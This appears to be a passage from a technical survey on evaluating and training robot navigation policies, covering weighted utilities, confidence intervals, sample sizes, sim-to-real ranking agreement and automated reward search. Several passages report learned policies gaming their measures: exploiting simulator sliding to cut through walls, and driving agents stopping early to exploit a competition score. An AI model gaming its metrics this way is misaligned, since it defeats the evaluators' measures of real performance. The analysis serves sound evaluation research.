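An equal-weight mean depends on how many families of each kind the evaluator defined, so it is not neutral. If the matrix contained two more families on which A scored 0.90 and B scored 0.80, A would have the higher equal-weight mean, 0.79 to 0.78. In the SAFTER results, SEA-Nav beats CBF-CF in three of the four columns but has the lower equal-weight mean, 58.9 per cent to 60.3 per cent. Adding a second family similar to low shift would reverse that order.

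Deployers who don't know the weights can again use a break-even weight. If the first two families keep their ratio of 80 to 15, B overtakes A once a faulty lidar affects more than 24 per cent of deliveries, which is probably far more than a building manager would expect. Searched scenarios have no natural frequency, so they belong in a separate column outside the weighted mean, and a deployer can set a minimum acceptable score for them.

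### Robustness as part of the utility

If the weights are right and the utility measures everything that matters, the weighted mean already accounts for robustness. If a policy fails when the lidar is faulty, those failures lower its weighted mean by the right amount, so an extra reward for robustness would count them twice.

The case for including it anyway depends on doubt about the weights. The conditions that surprise a robot are often ones whose frequency nobody has measured, and a deployer may reasonably accept a lower average in return for protection against a bad guess. One simple way to express this mixes the mean with the worst family:

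score(π) = (1 − λ) · Σ_F w_F · J_F(π) + λ · min_F J_F(π)

The combined score equals the weighted mean when λ = 0 and the worst-family score when λ = 1. B overtakes A when λ exceeds 0.20. Few people could justify a particular value of λ, but a facilities manager can find out how often a lidar fails. It is therefore better to estimate the weights first and use λ only for the remaining uncertainty.

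If the robot can detect a lidar fault, the operator could also use A normally and switch to B when a fault appears. With perfect detection, this combination would score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, beating both policies on the two means and the tail average and matching B's worst-family score.

### What has to stay the same

A difference between two entries in the matrix is informative only if the evaluator measured both in the same way. At least four parts of the test should stay fixed.

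Comparing scores across environment families requires the same utility, including its weights and thresholds, in each family. If an evaluator counts anything within 0.5 m of a person as an intrusion in the ordinary test but uses 0.3 m in the crowded test, the score may rise even though the robot comes closer to people.

The episode budget covers the number of episodes and the time allowed for each. All policies should attempt the same starts and goals, since a policy that gets short routes by chance can seem better than it is. A robot that averages half a metre per second can't complete a 40 m route in 60 seconds, so keeping a 60-second limit on longer routes mostly tests speed. Haro and colleagues doubled the limit from 60 to 120 seconds for their larger environments. Comparisons between policies are still fair because all of them had the longer limit, but comparisons with success rates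 during training reflect the extra time as well as the larger map.

The violation detector can change unintentionally between environments. Guerrier and colleagues used a tracked robot in the corridor, where a collision ended the trial. On the stairs and in the room with several doors, they used a legged robot whose built-in controller prevents collisions. The same bad steering decision would count as a collision for the tracked robot but might only leave the legged robot stuck. Using different robots is reasonable, since a tracked robot would struggle on the stairs, but their collision rates aren't directly comparable.

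Efficiency measures need a fixed reference path. Suppose the shortest route is 20 m, the robot receives a misleading 40 m path, and it drives 30 m. Its SPL is 20/30 = 0.67. If the evaluator used the suggested path as the reference, the score would be 40/40 = 1, and worse guidance would appear to make the robot more efficient. Haro and colleagues avoid this by always using the shortest path that a planner finds on the map. Since SPL also depends on route length, evaluators should compare it between families only over matching ranges of length.

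### Times and path lengths over successes alone

Researchers often report average time or path length only for successful episodes, because an episode that ends in a crash has no arrival time. The averages for two policies then cover different sets of episodes.

Suppose there are ten deliveries, six short and four long. Policy P completes all of them, taking 20 seconds for each short one and 60 for each long one, and averages 36 seconds. Policy Q takes 24 seconds for each short delivery and fails all the long ones, so it averages 24 seconds over its successes. Q appears a third faster, although it is slower on every delivery that both complete.

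Something similar may affect the SAFTER results. In the high-shift layout, a policy trained without any safety filter averaged 26.0 seconds over its successes, and SAFTER averaged 29.4. But the unfiltered policy succeeded in only 17.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 61.4 per cent for SAFTER. SEA-Nav never succeeded in that layout, so it has no average time. Cinun and Hu warn against interpreting these times without the success rates. SAFTER may also really be slower, since it tends to take wider detours around obstacles.

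Averaging over only successful episodes can also favour a method. Zhang and colleagues report that their method used 35 per cent less time and 28 per cent less energy than the runner-up at the highest noise level. Those averages cover only the episodes each boat completed, which were 42 per cent for their method and 37 per cent for the runner-up. Part of the saving could come from differences in which routes each boat completed, and this effect can't be separated from faster driving using the published averages.

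Average path length can be misleading even when it includes all episodes, because a crash shortens the path. On Guerrier and colleagues' 28 m office loop, a model called NaviBridger drove only 10.7 m on average and collided in nine of its ten trials.

One remedy is to compare times only on deliveries that every policy completed. In the ten-delivery example, this gives 20 seconds for P and 24 for Q. But the weakest policy then determines which deliveries remain, and they are usually the easiest. Adding SEA-Nav to this comparison in the high-shift layout would leave no episodes.

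Another remedy is to assign every failure the full time limit. With a limit of 120 seconds, P still averages 36 seconds and Q averages 62.4. This keeps all the episodes, but the size of the gap depends on the limit, and a robot that crashes in the first second gets the same time as one that wanders harmlessly until the limit. Evaluators should therefore report the time measure with the success and violation rates, and add the shared-episode comparison when enough episodes remain.

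## How far a measured score can be trusted

Suppose the arrival rates in the first comparison of two delivery policies, 95 per cent for policy A and 88 per cent for policy B, each came from 100 test deliveries. Another 100 deliveries per policy would give somewhat different rates, even if nothing about the robots or the building changed. Running more episodes reduces this sampling error, but not the error from a simulator that differs from the real building. A million simulated episodes would only give a more precise estimate of how the policy performs in the simulator.

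### Intervals and sample sizes

A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 per cent of repeated tests. For a measured success rate p̂ over n independent episodes, a good standard choice is the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

After 100 deliveries each, the interval runs from 89 to 98 per cent for A and from 80 to 93 per cent for B. With ten trials, the interval is too wide to be very useful. In Yang and colleagues' trials in a real hall, NavDP succeeded four times in ten and ViPlanner five times. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact alternative, for its error bars. Applied to Yang and colleagues' results, this method gives intervals of 12 to 74 per cent for NavDP and 19 to 81 per cent for ViPlanner.

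To plan a comparison, an evaluator chooses how often to accept a false alarm when the policies are equally good, and how often to detect a real difference of a given size. Common choices are 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions, and 80 per cent, which statisticians call the power of the test. The number of episodes per policy is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

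For true rates of 95 and 88 per cent, this is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1056)/0.0049, or about 245 episodes per policy. Separating 95 from 91.5 per cent takes about 800, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

About 40 episodes would be enough to distinguish A's contact rate of 20 per cent from B's 1 per cent. Distinguishing the policies on arrival minus contact would take about 175 if contacts are equally common in successful and failed trips. Evaluators should therefore calculate the sample size for the utility that decides the ranking, and calculate it separately for any measure with its own limit.

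The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. If a robot drives each of 24 routes ten times, it completes 240 episodes, but it may fail every time on a route with an awkward doorway. If the correlation between repeats of a route is 0.3, the 240 episodes provide only as much information as 240/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 65, independent ones, so testing new routes adds more information than repeating old ones.

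### Running both policies on the same episodes

An evaluator can reduce the number of episodes by giving both policies the same starts, goals and obstacles. Suppose A and B attempt the same 100 deliveries:

| | B arrives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A arrives** | 87 | 8 |
| **A fails** | 1 | 4 |

McNemar's test uses only the nine deliveries, out of 100, on which the policies had different results. If the policies were equally good, each of the nine would be as likely to favour B as A. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would then be 2 × (9 + 1)/2⁹, or 3.9 per cent. Treating the same results as two independent samples of 100 gives about 8 per cent, so the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level only in the paired test.

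If disagreements stayed this rare, about 140 shared deliveries would give 80 per cent power, instead of 245 separate ones per policy. This reduction depends on the policies tending to fail on the same deliveries. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 16 deliveries in 100, and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

McNemar's test works only for yes-or-no outcomes. For a utility with several terms, the evaluator can subtract B's score from A's on each delivery and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. Pairing is easier in a simulator, which can replay the same pedestrians, than in a lobby, where the visitors change.

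### Stopping a test early

Testing real robots is slow, so researchers are tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once the difference looks significant. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and with five equally spaced checks at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one is about 14 per cent.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed STEP, a test that lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. Before the first trial, the evaluator sets an acceptable false-alarm rate and a maximum number of trials, and a program decides for every possible pair of running totals whether to declare a winner or continue. The program divides the false-alarm allowance evenly over the trials, so with a 5 per cent allowance and a maximum of 500 trials, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points. It then makes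 the set of totals at which testing stops as large as the allowance permits.

Their experiments used robot arms, but the test applies to any policy with a success rate. In a towel-folding task, two policies succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of 50 trials each, and STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum set beforehand. When the success rates were closer, at 68 and 76 per cent, STEP reached no decision after 100 trials per policy. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of this size takes about 500 trials per policy, ten times the usual number in their field. The sample-size formula gives a similar figure, about 490.

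STEP can't yet be used with a utility that has graded scores, and because it uses only each policy's total successes, testing the policies on the same episodes doesn't improve the comparison. Separate tests in several environment families also need a stricter threshold. If there are no real differences in ten independent families, testing each at the 5 per cent level gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Snyder and colleagues tested each of three tasks at the 1 per cent level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 3 per cent or below.

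### No violations in 300 episodes

A robot that touches nobody in 300 test deliveries has a measured contact rate of zero, but a robot with a true rate of 1 per cent would produce the same clean record with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. In general, after n clean episodes, the upper 95 per cent bound on the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a building manager accepts one collision per 10 km and each route is 20 m, the limit is one collision in 500 deliveries. Showing that a policy meets this limit takes about 1,500 deliveries without a collision, or 150 hours at six minutes each. If one collision occurs, the total rises to about 2,400 deliveries. Showing that a policy causes fewer than one injury per million deliveries would take about three million deliveries without an injury, which is hardly possible before deployment.

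The bound covers only the conditions tested. If all 300 deliveries took place at night, they provide little evidence about the contact rate at lunchtime.

### Variation between training runs

Training the same network twice with different random seeds usually gives two policies of different quality. Anyone claiming that one training method is better than another therefore has to train several policies with each method. This variation doesn't matter when choosing between two finished policies, because only those two need to be tested.

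Extra episodes can't replace extra training runs. Suppose a method's policies have an average success rate of 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the researchers test three of them for 1,000 episodes each. The standard error from having only three policies is 5/√3, or 2.9 points. The standard error from the 3,000 episodes is 0.5 points, so even a million more episodes would barely improve the estimate.

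Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a stratified bootstrap for scores from several runs on several tasks. A program randomly draws from each task's runs, with replacement, calculates the overall score, and repeats this many times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. They found that this works with as few as ten runs per task, but that three runs give intervals that are too narrow. But ten runs can be too few for some tasks. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried several kinds of interval on ten runs of a small task in which an agent has to reach a goal without crossing puddles. Four of them missed the true average, and accurate bootstrap intervals needed about 20 runs.

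Agarwal and colleagues also propose summarising scores by the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. This stops a few unusual runs from deciding a comparison of algorithms, but it can hide bad runs that matter in deployment. If eight runs succeed in 92, 91, 90, 90, 89, 88, 30 and 20 per cent of episodes, the interquartile mean is 89 per cent and the ordinary mean is 74 per cent. Anyone who retrains the robot for each new building risks getting a run like the last two.

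### Nine policies in a real room and its copy

All these methods treat the simulator as if it were the building. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested how well simulated scores predict real ones. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat, the simulator that VLN-SAFE later used. They used nine policies trained in simulation, which differed in their sensors and training simulator settings.

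Each policy steered a small wheeled robot along five routes in each layout, three times per route, and attempted the same 45 episodes in simulation. An episode counted as a success if the policy signalled arrival within 0.2 m of the goal in at most 200 steps. The 405 real episodes took about 40 hours.

Kadian and colleagues measured agreement by the Pearson correlation between nine policies' scores in simulation and their scores in reality. A correlation of 1 means the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. With settings close to those of a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation was 0.18 for success and 0.60 for SPL. Almost every policy succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. When the policies were ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs changed order between simulation and reality.

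One cause was that the simulator let agents slide along obstacles. It measured each sliding step as a straight line, even when that line passed through a wall. Policies trained at large scale had learned to exploit this to cut corners, and some of their paths were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible route. These shortcuts failed on the physical robot, which stops when it touches something. Sliding still raised success rates when Pham and colleagues tested published agents six years later.

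Kadian and colleagues then kept the policies fixed and tried 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. Agreement was best with sliding off and no noise. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and only five pairs changed order. Real robots do move with some noise, so the most predictive setting was not the most realistic in every respect. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model did not match conditions in the room.

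The improved correlations are probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room they used to report the result. With only nine policies, the intervals are also wide, roughly −0.55 to 0.75 for the original success correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 for the new one. A real improvement is still likely, because the sliding exploit explains why the original simulator scored some policies too high.

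### Getting the order right

A correlation summarises all the policies, but a deployer needs to know how bad it would be to pick the wrong one. Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, comes closer to this. For each pair of policies i and j, the violation is the gap between their real scores if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. The measure takes each policy's worst violation and averages these over the n policies:

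MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Zero means that no pair is in the wrong order. Here are the success rates of three policies in a building and in two simulators:

| | Policy K | Policy L | Policy M | Average error | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real building | 90% | 86% | 60% | | |
| Simulator X | 70% | 72% | 45% | 16 points | 0.03 |
| Simulator Y | 88% | 87% | 89% | 11 points | 0.29 |

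A deployer who trusted simulator Y would pick policy M and lose 30 points of real success, even though Y has the smaller average error. Simulator X's scores are far too low, but choosing by them loses only 4 points. An error that lowers every score equally doesn't change the choice. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues, for ranking, that choosing a model is a relative decision.

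MMRV, calculated from the average SPL scores that Kadian and colleagues published, falls from 0.11 with the simulator's contest settings to about 0.04 after retuning. The same policy ranked first in both versions of the simulator and on the robot, so someone choosing by SPL alone would have picked correctly even before the retuning. But the two policies that tied for second in the contest settings came fourth and sixth in the real room.

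Deciding whether to deploy a robot at all requires actual rates as well as a ranking of policies, because the decision may depend on a 5 per cent limit on contacts or a comparison with leaving the robot parked. A simulator can also rank policies correctly on each separate measure and still rank them wrongly by utility. Suppose utility is the arrival rate minus the contact rate, and a simulator gives the right arrival rates, 95 per cent for policy A and 88 per cent for policy B, but misses 70 per cent of contacts. A's contact rate then appears as 6 per cent instead of 20, and B's as 0.3 per cent instead of 1. The simulator still correctly ranks A first on arrival and B first on contact. But it ranks A first on utility, with 0.89 against 0.877 for B, when the true values are 0.75 for A and 0.87 for B. Evaluators should therefore check the simulator's ranking on the utility itself.

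### Navigation results since 2020

Later navigation tests show both good agreement and large failures. Robohub's *Visual navigation to objects in real homes* (2023) describes a study in which a robot searched six unfamiliar homes for objects such as a couch or a toilet. Three kinds of system had these success rates:

| System | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, with learned parts | 81% | 90% |
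| Classical mapping and planning | 78% | 80% |
| One network from camera to action | 77% | 23% |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank violation is zero, but you couldn't tell from the simulated scores that one system would fail in most real attempts. That system worked directly from camera images, which look different in simulation, whereas the modular system first converted the images into a map of labelled objects.

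The causes of failure also differed between simulation and real homes. The modular system failed in 19 per cent of simulated episodes, and errors in the building scans caused 15 of those 19 percentage points. In real homes, most of its failures came from the depth sensor, which navigation simulators usually treat as perfect. An engineer working only from the simulated failures would have tried to fix the wrong problems.

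In 2026, Wang and colleagues found a similar drop for robots that follow written directions. A method using one network and a colour camera succeeded in 61 per cent of simulated episodes but 22 per cent of real ones across ten scenes. A system that planned waypoints and left the steering to separate software succeeded in 51 per cent of the real episodes.

Scanning the building where the robot will work can improve the prediction. For *EmbodiedSplat* (2025), Chhablani and colleagues made simulated copies of rooms from phone recordings and tested policies that had to reach the place shown in a photograph. They report correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between simulated and real success. But they ran the real tests in one lounge, with ten episodes per policy, so a measured success rate of 70 per cent has a confidence interval from 35 to 93 per cent.

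The same study gives a reason not to test a policy only in the simulator where it trained. Two policies trained from scratch on simulated copies of the lounge succeeded almost every time in those copies. In the real lounge, one succeeded in five of its ten episodes and the other in one. The policy that did better had trained on a copy that kept more visual detail.

Simulators can also be too strict. *GASE* (2026) tested navigation in a reconstructed scene and on a physical robot, and the success rate was lower in simulation, which it attributes to the simulator's stricter treatment of collisions. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) offers environments for both navigation and robot arms, but its published comparison with real performance covers only arms.

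### Evidence from robot arms

Most recent measurements of rank violation come from robot arms. They show how much agreement can vary between simulators, but their numbers may not apply to navigation. An arm's success can depend on friction and a few millimetres of alignment, while a mobile robot's depends more on recognising places and avoiding people over a long route.

*A Practical Recipe* compared three simulators on the same five policies, changing the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. It used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of scores:

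| Simulator | Average rank correlation | Range across types of change | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.128 |

VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking perfectly when the instructions changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the visual conditions changed. A simulator that works for one environment family may therefore fail for another. Some of the disagreement may be sampling error, since each real score comes from only five trials per task and type of change.

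Other results range from nearly perfect to poor. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 for five types of policy on seven tasks. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low, but the order of the three policies was always right. A random order of three is correct one time in six. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58, with the largest drops on tasks that needed precise alignment or complicated contact.

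More trials can improve the measured agreement between simulated and real results without any change to the simulator. In *RoboWorld* (2026), where a neural network generates the simulated video, the correlation with a real leaderboard rose as the number of trials increased. *RoboWorld* attributes the rise to the wider range of scenes and tasks, but more trials also reduce sampling error, which would have a similar effect.

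### What a small real trial adds

A few real episodes are usually enough to expose a large fault. If a simulator flaw makes a policy fail in 30 per cent of real episodes, the chance of seeing at least one such failure in ten episodes is 97 per cent. The recordings may also reveal a cause that the simulator leaves out, such as a depth camera's failure to detect a glass door.

A real trial can also correct a simulated score, but merging the two sets of episodes would waste it. Suppose a policy succeeds in 9,200 of 10,000 simulated deliveries and 43 of 50 real ones. The combined success rate is 92 per cent, as if the real trial had never happened. It is better to repeat the 50 real deliveries in the simulator with the same starts and goals, and then calculate

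estimate = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) over the matched deliveries

If the policy succeeds in 46 of the 50 matched deliveries in simulation, the correction is (43 − 46)/50, or −6 points, and the estimate is 86 per cent. If four deliveries succeeded only in simulation and one only in the building, the standard error is 4.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the real deliveries alone. All the simulated deliveries together add about as much precision as 12 more real ones. The gain would be larger if the simulator predicted individual outcomes better. If it predicted them badly, the corrected estimate could be less precise than one from the real deliveries alone.

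Fifty deliveries provide almost no information about rare harms. If none involves a contact with a person, the true contact rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent. A million simulated deliveries without a contact do not lower this bound unless separate evidence shows that the simulator represents people, sensors and contacts correctly, and 50 uneventful real deliveries can't provide that evidence.

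Engineers can learn more about a hazard by staging it. They might have a padded dummy emerge from a doorway 50 times as the robot approaches. If the robot always stops, its failure rate in that situation is below 5.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If building records show that someone steps out in front of a trolley about once per 1,000 deliveries, and real people move much like the dummy, the rate of these collisions is below about 6 per 100,000 deliveries. This bound applies only to collisions at doorways, and any hazard that nobody thought to stage would need its own test.

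## Training, selecting and tuning with the utility

In most navigation tasks, a robot would learn very slowly or not at all if its only reward were the task utility, given as a single number at the end of each episode. If the utility measures what the deployer wants, this reward would still weigh arrivals against contacts correctly from the start, and the robot would gain nothing by driving in circles.

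### One number per episode

Suppose an untrained delivery robot reaches its goal by chance once in 10,000 episodes. If the utility counts only arrivals, almost every episode scores zero, so the learning algorithm can't distinguish good movements from bad ones. With a limit of 122 seconds per episode, the first success could take about 340 hours of simulated driving. A utility that also penalizes contacts gives more feedback, but it can teach an untrained robot to stand still.

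Even a robot that often succeeds learns little from each final score. A 40-second delivery contains 200 decisions, and the score doesn't show which of them mattered. This is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose turning left at a junction instead of right raises the chance of arrival from 50 to 50.5 per cent. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting this difference from outcomes alone takes about 157,000 episodes with each turn. A reward for progress distinguishes the two turns within seconds if one leads towards the goal and the other away from it. Learning algorithms need fewer episodes than the formula suggests because they share experience between similar situations, but the final score is still a weak signal.

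*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) compared policies trained on the bare success signal with policies trained on rewards from an automated search, using the same training settings. The ten tasks, such as closing a door or stacking blocks, were for a pair of simulated robot hands. Policies trained on the success signal succeeded in 1.4 per cent of attempts on average, against 91.8 per cent for those trained on the searched rewards. The comparison favours the search somewhat, since its figure is for the best of up to 128 candidate rewards per task, but luck can't explain a gap of 90 points. The gap may be smaller in navigation, where a robot with short routes can sometimes reach its goal by chance.

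### Training close to the utility

One compromise is to start with shaping and gradually remove it. In general form, the reward at stage k of training is

R_k = R_task + w_k · F

where R_task measures outcomes, F is the shaping, and the weight w_k falls from 1 towards 0. Yokoyama and colleagues, who proposed scoring robots by completion time, used a decaying schedule and report that their robots learned faster routes than with fixed shaping.

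Once a robot can reliably reach its goal, it no longer needs shaping rewards, so later training can remove them and correct the bad habits they encouraged. Removing them earlier brings back the problem they were added to solve.

A designer can also reward an outcome that builds up during the episode. *CaRL* (2025) trains driving planners on a simple reward for completing the route. Each metre of a 1 km route is worth 0.1 per cent of the total, so the car gets feedback immediately, and passengers care about completing the route. But route completion alone does not count collisions, so the designer still has to decide how heavily to penalise them.

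A third option is to have a program learn the reward from the utility. Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with the scoring formula of a 2020 driving competition:

score = 0.4 · A · (1 − B/B_max) + 0.1 · (1 − C/W) + 0.5 · D/L

A is the share of trips completed without a serious infraction, B is the average time, and B_max is the maximum time. C is the average distance from the lane centre, W is half the road width, D is the average distance driven along the route, and L is the route's length. The first term multiplies two averages, so no ordinary per-step reward adds up exactly to this score.

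The method alternates between two phases. In the first phase, a neural network assigns several rewards to each step, and a second function combines their totals. The program adjusts both until the result roughly matches the score on batches of recorded drives. In the second phase, the policy trains on these learned rewards and produces new drives, which the program uses to improve the match.

The resulting policy scored higher than policies trained on the hand-written rewards of the competition's winner and runner-up. A simpler algorithm that used the competition score directly did poorly, as one would expect given the credit assignment problem.

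A policy trained this way inherits any faults in the formula. A car that stays in the centre of its lane but crashes halfway scores 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, while one that stays parked in the centre of a lane scores 0.1. The formula therefore fails the earlier check that a crash should score below staying parked.

Qian and colleagues also used the same formula to train the reward, to pick the best of several updated policies in each round, and to compare the finished methods. They repeated the training with 20 new random seeds for the final figures. Repeating the training guards against a lucky run but does not show whether a policy exploits the formula.

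### How selection weakens a test

A utility is most independent when developers use it only to report on a finished policy, because the result has no influence on that policy. It becomes less independent if they use it to choose among saved versions of a policy, less so again if they use it to tune the reward's weights, and least independent if a program uses it to search through hundreds of rewards.

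Suppose developers save 20 versions of a policy during training, all with a true success rate of 90 per cent, and test each on 100 episodes. The best version will score about 95 per cent on average, because the developers are picking the luckiest result. With 128 equally good versions, the best will score about 97 per cent. Testing each version on 1,000 episodes lowers the best score among 20 to about 92 per cent.

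Testing the winner on fresh episodes removes this error, and its expected score returns to 90 per cent. Fresh episodes don't correct flaws in the utility or the simulator. If a simulator fails to register contact with glass, a search for fast deliveries will tend to favour policies that drive through glass doors. The CARLA entrants who stopped their cars early needed to adjust only one number to exploit the driving score, and a large search has many more chances to find a flaw like that.

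To keep selection separate from reporting, Yokoyama and colleagues randomly divided 14 buildings not used in training into two groups of seven. They chose a saved version of each robot by its completion-time score in the first group and reported its results in the second. Because the groups share no buildings, this also protects against choosing a version that happens to suit particular floor plans. Seven buildings are still a small sample, however many episodes are run in them.

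Developers can also choose a saved version without using the utility. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward-design methods, tested 30 design choices on simulated robot arms and simple moving bodies. Keeping the version with the highest training return, instead of the last one, was one of only four choices that clearly helped. This method depends on return and success rising together within a training run, and it is unsuitable for comparing policies trained on different rewards.

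### Tuning a reward by hand

Reward designers commonly change a weight, train a policy, watch what it does and try again. According to *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), which cites *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92 per cent of practitioners tune rewards by hand and 89 per cent report suboptimal rewards. Booth and colleagues warn that trial and error can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm.

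A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a delivery robot can take a 150-step shortcut through a crowded lobby or a 180-step detour around it. Arrival earns 10 points. On the shortcut, expected contacts near the end cost p points, and the detour has none. With discount factor γ, the robot prefers the detour if

γ¹⁸⁰ · 10 > γ¹⁵⁰ · (10 − p)

or p > 10 · (1 − γ³⁰). A designer working with γ = 0.995 finds that the detour wins once p is above 1.4. She sets the contact penalty so that p is 2, sees the robot avoid the lobby, and stops tuning. A colleague then trains a robot on the same reward with γ = 0.99. The threshold is now 2.6, so the optimal policy drives through the crowd.

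The colleague could not detect the problem by inspecting the reward, because the penalty worked for the algorithm used to tune it. Before reusing a tuned reward, a designer should therefore train with at least one other algorithm or discount factor and compare the resulting policies using the task utility.

If the designer checks the utility after every change to the reward, the reward can also come to fit the test maps and any gaps in the utility. The designer is then selecting rewards by hand, often without recording the number of attempts.

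### An automated search for crowd navigation

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) automated this process for a robot that has to cross a crowd. The simulated space is 12 m square and contains up to 20 people, who avoid one another but don't react to the robot. A language model writes each candidate reward as a short program. Training a full policy on every candidate would be slow, so the search has three stages, with the faster tests first.

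The search starts from a simple reward that gives 10 points for arrival, −20 for a collision, and otherwise an amount based on distance. In the published program, that amount increases with distance from the start, regardless of where the goal is. A robot standing still 6 m from its start would earn 12 points per step, more than it would get for arriving. This may be an error in the published version. The search keeps revising the reward anyway, but someone who looked only at returns might not notice the fault.

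In the first stage, the language model writes eight candidate rewards, and the program evaluates them without training a policy. It uses recorded trajectories from 100 scenarios, ten per scenario. At each moment, the program ranks the ten trajectories by a set of rules and again by the total reward the candidate has given each one so far. The candidate's score is the average correlation between the two rankings. The language model receives these scores and writes modified or combined rewards, for ten generations that take minutes each.

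This resembles the check by Muslimani and colleagues, but it compares a function's ranking with one produced by rules instead of a person's. The rules prioritize success, then progress, then collisions, so a robot that gets further before hitting someone can rank above one that stops safely.

In the second stage, each candidate reward is used to train a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the policy is then tested in 50 short episodes. The language model receives the success rate, navigation time, path length, time spent intruding on people's predicted positions and average closest distance to a person. It then edits the reward to correct any weaknesses. The 16 rounds require 128 small training runs, or about a million steps in total.

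The third stage has three rounds. Each round trains a full policy on each of the eight candidates for 10 million steps and tests it on 500 episodes, and the language model then uses the same five measures to edit the rewards again. These 24 full runs take 240 million steps, over 200 times as many as the second stage. The language model then ranks the final candidates.

The published comparison uses the five measures that steered the search, plus collision and timeout rates. Every episode ends in success, a collision or a timeout, so the two added rates only show how the failures divide. Zhao and colleagues describe no separate set of scenes for the final comparison. When people's speeds, sizes and goals varied, three rewards gave these results with the same type of policy network:

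| Measure | Hand-written reward (CrowdNav++) | Another automated search (CARD) | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 89.4% | 91.4% | 93.2% |
| Collision | 7.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Timeout | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Intrusion-time ratio | 4.18 | 7.20 | 7.71 |
| Average closest distance to a person | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

EvoNav's robot succeeds more often and collides less than the robot trained with the hand-written reward, but its intrusion ratio is nearly twice as high. The language model received this ratio throughout the second and third stages. It had no fixed formula for weighing the five measures, so nobody decided in advance how much extra intrusion to accept for a higher success rate. If the ratio is a percentage of time, the hand-written reward gives the better policy when one percentage point of intrusion matters more than about 1.1 percentage points of success.

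EvoNav's 1.9-point lead over CARD is harder to interpret, because luck in selection could have raised both methods' scores. If eight policies all had a true success rate of 93 per cent, the best of them on 500 episodes would score about 1.6 points above that rate on average. Testing each method's selected policy on fresh episodes would give a better comparison.

The screening depends on tests that use few resources putting rewards in roughly the right order. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues show that the scores have similar distributions in all three stages. But two stages could have identical distributions even if the best reward in one were the worst in the other. A rank correlation between the stages would directly measure how well the order holds.

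Full training changed the mix of failures more than the success rate. Between the second and third stages, success rose from 92.9 to 93.2 per cent, while collisions fell from 5.9 to 4.5 per cent and timeouts rose from 1.4 to 2.3 per cent. A deployer would probably welcome exchanging some collisions for timeouts, but a search based only on success would barely favour the change.

### Evaluators kept out of the search

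*ROOT* separates the search from the final judgement more clearly, although its tasks are about how legged robots move and don't involve navigating to a goal. A user might ask a four-legged robot to trot, moving diagonal pairs of legs together, but a robot that drags its hind legs can still earn a high reward for moving forward.

In *ROOT*'s search, the video model Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews video of each trained policy and describes what is wrong. Language models use these descriptions and the history of attempts to choose which reward to revise next. The search finally selects the policy whose description best matches the request. Three other video models then rate the selected policies without being given the reward code or the method that produced each one. Sadikoglu and colleagues also measured the movements from simulator data and asked people to compare pairs of videos for three of the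 seven tasks.

The panel gave *ROOT* an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. Excluding ties, people preferred *ROOT* in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on the task, so the low end was close to an even split.

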